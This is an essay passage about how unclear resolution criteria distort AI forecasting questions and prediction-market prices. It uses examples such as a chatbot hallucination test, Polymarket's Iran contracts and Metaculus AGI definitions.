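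Before publishing, the author should test the current chatbots. DeepSeek has reported 97.1% on the original SimpleQA, so with web search one of the three might pass on the first day. The author would then need a harder test, not just a lower error threshold, because at error rates near 1% mistakes in the test itself can affect the result.

Three chatbots would produce up to 3,000 answers, which would take each of the two fact-checkers up to 50 hours to grade at one minute per answer. An AI grader would cost much less, but the resolution criteria would have to specify its version and prompt, and forecasters would have to account for its errors.

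The new question also covers much less than the old one. A chatbot could pass and still invent court cases in a long legal memo. The author could add a second question on what share of the citations in long answers lead to a real source, a third on unsupported claims in summaries, and a fourth on whether a named panel of five people who use chatbots at work would rely on the answers without checking them. If a chatbot passed the short test but the panel would not rely on its answers, the platform should report both results.

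## What unclear criteria do to the probabilities people quote

Forecasters who answer a vague question have to allow for each way the resolver might read it. Their probability is a weighted average over the possible readings:

P(yes) = P(reading 1) × P(yes under reading 1) + P(reading 2) × P(yes under reading 2) + …

P(reading 1) is the chance that the resolver applies the first reading, and these chances add up to 1.

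Take the invented question "Will an AI system run a profitable company by the end of 2027?" On a strict reading, no person may take part in any decision. On a lenient one, the AI makes the daily decisions and a person signs the contracts. A forecaster thinks the resolver has a 70% chance of choosing the strict reading, under which yes has a 2% chance, and a 30% chance of choosing the lenient one, under which yes has a 60% chance:

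0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.014 + 0.18 = 19.4%

This probability is the best forecast of how the question will resolve, but it is almost ten times the right figure for the strict reading and about a third of the right figure for the lenient one.

If the author then clarifies the question, the forecast moves to 2% or 60%, even though no development in AI caused the change. Someone who saw the probability triple overnight might reasonably assume that a company had announced a breakthrough.

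The mixture can also mislead people who act on it. A ministry might decide to draft new company law if the chance were above 10%. It would start drafting at 19.4%, but if it is worried only about companies with no human in charge, the relevant chance is 2%.

A good track record doesn't rule this problem out. If forecasters gave 19.4% to many questions like this one and correctly judged how likely the resolvers were to say yes, about 19.4% would resolve yes, and their calibration would look perfect. That would show they can predict resolutions, which isn't what the ministry needs.

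Resolvers often choose a reading after seeing what happened, and an impressive near miss may make them more lenient. Each "P(yes under reading)" in the formula should therefore be the chance of yes given that the resolver ends up applying that reading. Polymarket also pays 50 cents per contract if the ruling is "unknown", so a 10% chance of that ruling would raise the value of a yes contract in this example from 19.4 to 22.5 cents.

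### Agreement about AI and disagreement in numbers

Three forecasters consider the same question about the AI-run company:

| Forecaster | Yes if strict | Yes if lenient | Chance the resolver is lenient | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2% | 60% | 30% | 19.4% |
| Ben | 2% | 60% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Carla | 2% | 30% | 62% | 19.4% |

Asha and Ben agree completely about AI, but her forecast is more than twice his because he expects a stricter resolver. Arguing about AI would not bring their forecasts closer. Asha and Carla give the same number, although Carla considers the lenient outcome only half as likely. A journalist comparing the three forecasts would wrongly conclude that Asha and Ben disagree about AI and that Asha and Carla agree.

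Real forecasts of AGI can be further apart than this. In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, while the Metaculus median for "general" AI was November 2030. Much of this gap is probably real disagreement about the technology, but nobody can tell how much until both sides make forecasts using the same definition.

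### Different prices for the same event

If unclear criteria affect prices, similar contracts on different platforms might trade at different prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms, using data up to August 2025. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or closely related market on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from where they should have been, after accounting for trading costs.

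Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps to obstacles to trading rather than to different beliefs. If yes costs 50 cents on one platform and 54 on another, a trader can buy yes on the first and no on the second for 96 cents in total, and collect a dollar whatever happens. Enough such trades would close the gap. But neither platform recognises the other's contract, so the trader's money is stuck until both markets resolve, which may take months. Few people find this worthwhile, so the gap persists.

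Small differences between platforms are therefore normal even when the rules are the same. They can't explain a gap as wide as the one before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, when the probability of an AI winning gold was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold.

The 2024 US presidential election is a harder case to interpret. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid out when news organisations declared him the winner, while Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. Before the election-night call, the prices differed by about 3 cents on average and sometimes by 7.

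The different rules probably don't explain that gap. Gebele and Matthes calculate a guaranteed profit from buying yes on Polymarket and no on Kalshi, which is possible only if yes was cheaper on Polymarket. By their analysis, the Polymarket contract paid out in more situations, so yes should have cost at least as much there as on Kalshi.

Differences in rules are also easy to miss. Both platforms ran markets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. The program that Gebele and Matthes wrote to match contracts treated the two markets as equivalent, and so did the person who checked its work. Someone comparing two headlines is even less likely to notice the difference. Gebele and Matthes conclude that no single "market probability" of an event currently exists.

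### Two contracts about Iran

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a case in which unclear criteria seem to have moved prices sharply. Traders on Polymarket put $269 million into a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. On 3 April, special forces entered Iran to rescue the crew of a downed F-15E. In Nechepurenko's data, the average daily price of yes fell from 26% that day to 1.5% two days later, apparently because traders doubted that a rescue counted. It was 0.1% on 9 April, when the contract resolved yes.

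Nechepurenko's prices are probably for "no". Fi put "yes" at 99.9% on 5 April in *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*. Fi is an AI system that posts on a traders' forum, so it isn't a strong source by itself, but it also quoted the contract's rules, which count special forces and exclude only pilots who have been shot down. If the prices are reversed, "yes" rises from 74% to 98.5% in the two days after the rescue, which fits both the rules and Fi's figure.

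*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* uses the same prices to argue that a statistical test wrongly classed people who bet on no as unskilled. If the prices are reversed, most traders understood the rules and that example fails.

A contract from June is better evidence. Traders bet more than $120 million on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that a qualifying agreement had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. On 15 June, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Traders who had bet yes pointed out that both governments had confirmed a deal. Those who had bet no answered that it included a 60-day ceasefire and left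 Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks.

Trading continued during the dispute, as 杨 notes in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, so people could bet on the ruling itself. The announcement was public by then, and the main uncertainty was how UMA's voters would read the rules. If yes is certain under the lenient reading and impossible under the strict one, the formula becomes very short:

P(yes) = P(lenient reading)

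At that point, the price was mostly a forecast of the vote. Dina reports that nine token holders control half the voting power, so traders might have done best to research those nine. By 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to yes.

One trader who lost about $2,300 complained to Calcalist that the rules required a written agreement and that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline. Chepkova (2026) observed in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that financial markets had largely moved on while Polymarket's traders were still debating whether the event had happened.

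Earlier that month, UMA's voters had settled another dispute, over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. They chose "no", but according to The Block, some traders objected that the company had sold before the deadline and disclosed the sale only afterwards. A question on whether a company will "have" a certain AI model by the end of the year raises the same problem if the company finishes the model in December and announces it in January.

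The best AI example of criteria moving a price is still the 2026 olympiad market, which fell after two companies reported perfect scores.

### What accuracy records leave out

Platforms and forecasters often cite their past accuracy as a reason to trust their forecasts. Their track records include only the questions that were resolved. If forecasters would have done badly on the annulled questions, leaving them out makes the record look better than it should.

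In the survey on OpenAI's risk levels, one decision about resolution nearly doubled the average Brier score, where lower is better. The median forecasts scored 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 on the three questions that resolved, an average of 0.26. The organisers had planned to resolve the CBRN question, which had the worst score, as ambiguous. If they had done so, the average would have been 0.14.

The effect can also go the other way if forecasters would have got the annulled questions right. The median forecast of 40% on the survey's annulled persuasion question would have scored 0.16 if the answer had been no and 0.36 if it had been yes. An annulled question has no outcome, so nobody can correct the average for leaving it out.

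Researchers can exclude the same kind of event when they choose which markets to study. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, looked for signs of insider trading by measuring how far prices moved before the news became public. The study included 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases. The method needs a clear date for the event, and a program set aside 14 of the 32 because words such as "strike" and "custody" left it unclear which event would count. After further checks, only one of the 32 could be scored. The vague markets were a large part of what Nechepurenko wanted to study, but the final results provide almost no information about them.

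Accuracy records don't cover the best-known AGI forecasts, because both Metaculus questions were still open when people last recorded their dates in 2026. The community prediction's Brier score of 0.108 comes from questions that resolved in 2021. People who cite it to support an AGI date assume that the same skill carries over to a much longer-term and vaguer question.

### How forecasts lose their fine print

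Summaries of forecasts tend to leave out the criteria. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that covers AI risk, reports that "Metaculus aggregates" give AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, without specifying which AGI question it means or what would count. The dates fit the question on "general" AI, which requires a robot to assemble a model car, better than the one on weakly general AI. Someone quoting the weaker question could just as accurately write that Metaculus forecasts AGI in 2027.

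According to the same page, different definitions of AGI shift predictions by 10 to 20 years. By that estimate, the missing definition makes a bigger difference than the four years between 2027 and 2031.

Longterm Wiki recommends the Metaculus forecast as a reference point for how informed forecasters assess AGI timelines, and cites it in an article on self-improving AI. But the Metaculus criteria don't test whether a system can do AI research. A system could meet them without being able to improve itself, and one that can improve itself might fail because it can't assemble a model car, which the criteria also require.

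A summary can avoid this with only a few more lines. Longterm Wiki also describes a forecasting post that gives the Metaculus median as mid-2030. That description lists the required tests, gives the middle half of the forecasts as 2026 to 2039, and includes a warning that a system that passed might still be unable to replace human workers.

In an online discussion, one participant cited Metaculus's AGI question without giving its criteria. Another pointed out that the question's definition was considerably weaker than "transformative AI", a term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The first participant admitted to not having read the definition carefully enough. The critic said this was mostly not the first participant's fault, since others had made similar mistakes, and thought that forecasters and Metaculus should make headlines match the rules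 more closely.

A report writer who had used the forecast gave a different defence. The criteria left out part of what the report meant by AGI, but the writer had thought that part was implied. Whether that is reasonable depends on how forecasters interpret the question. If they mostly answer the headline, quoting their median as a forecast of AGI is fairly accurate, although the eventual scores may be unfair to them. If they follow the rules, the median is a forecast of a few specific tests. The critic expected forecasters to give the exact rules considerable weight.

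Evidence supports both views. The forecast dates for general and weakly general AI have moved by very different amounts since October 2025, which suggests that many forecasters were thinking about the particular tests.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute points the other way. It asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists. The median answer among about 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) was 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Bostrom will turn 77 in 2050 and would turn 127 in 2100. Unless the rules allowed someone to answer in his place, most of that increase must come from people who were forecasting whether AGI would exist, rather than whether Bostrom would say so.

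Policy researchers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an event that is easy to observe. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) concerns whether a government would declare by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved within its country. The background text defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and quotes predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the outcome depends only on what a government declares. A government might keep AGI secret, or falsely claim to have it for prestige. A low forecast on this question would therefore be poor evidence that AGI was far away.

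Forecasters can also predict what an ordinary statistic would be if a described scenario happened. In a survey published in March 2026, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public predicted how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Experts expected about 4% in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. Official statistics will show how fast the economy grew, but somebody will have to decide whether AI surpassed humans on enough tasks to count as "many".

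Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* took the opposite approach and put the spirit of the question before any fixed test. Its creator preferred to define AGI as "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI that could take over a remote employee's job, but thought this definition might be flawed too, and so asked people not to trade until enough clarifying questions had been answered. This approach protects the meaning of the headline, but any price from before the clarifications would mix several definitions of AGI.

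### Whether the trend is more reliable than the level

People who cite AGI forecasts can reasonably reply to these objections that even if the median date is wrong for any particular definition, a change in it should show whether forecasters expect AI to advance faster or slower than before. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high can still show that someone is losing weight.

This works as long as the chances of the different readings stay the same. In the example of the AI-run company, good news about AI might raise the probability of yes under the lenient reading from 60% to 80%. The overall forecast would then rise from 19.4% to 25.4%, which is the right direction but much less than 20 points.

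A change in the forecast can mislead readers about AI progress if forecasters have changed their minds about how the resolver will read the question. If the chance of a lenient reading rises from 30% to 50%, the forecast rises from 19.4% to 31% with no news about AI. Even if bad news about AI simultaneously lowers the probability of a yes under the lenient reading from 60% to 40%, the forecast still rises, to 21%.

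Something like this may have happened to the question on weakly general AI, whose rules have become easier to meet in one respect and stricter in another. A graph of the median since 2020 therefore shows opinions about a question that has changed. New forecasters have also joined, which can move the median even if nobody changes their mind.

Deadlines create another false trend. When a question asks whether something will happen by a fixed date, the probability normally falls as time passes without it happening. Nechepurenko's *Information Leakage at Population Scale* found that prices in many markets seemed to move away from the correct answer before the event. For recent markets on formal regulatory decisions, adjusting for the passage of time removed almost all of this apparent movement, changing the median score from −0.21 to −0.02.

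The same adjustment changes the picture for SneakySly's market on hallucinations, which fell from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026. If a fix had been equally likely to arrive in each remaining month, the passage of those 15 months would have lowered the price to about 45% by itself:

1 − (1 − 0.58)^(35 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.45

Here 50 and 35 are roughly the number of months left before the end of 2028. The assumption is crude, since a fix might be more likely in later years and the market mainly depends on SneakySly's judgement at the end. But the shorter time left could account for more than two-thirds of the fall, which would leave little evidence that traders had become more pessimistic about the technology.

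Forecasts on different AGI questions can also move in opposite directions. Longterm Wiki reports that the median AGI forecast has dropped from 50 years away to 5 since 2020. Ethan Mollick noted in March 2026 that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. Someone who quotes only one of these trends can make it seem that expectations have moved sharply earlier or sharply later, depending on which one they choose.

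A shift in a forecast over a few months, under the same resolution criteria, is more convincing evidence that expectations have changed. The recent shift in the forecast date for AGI probably shows that forecasters expect faster progress. But a government deciding whether to have new safety rules ready by 2028 or by 2035 needs the date itself as well as the trend, and the date depends on what counts as AGI.
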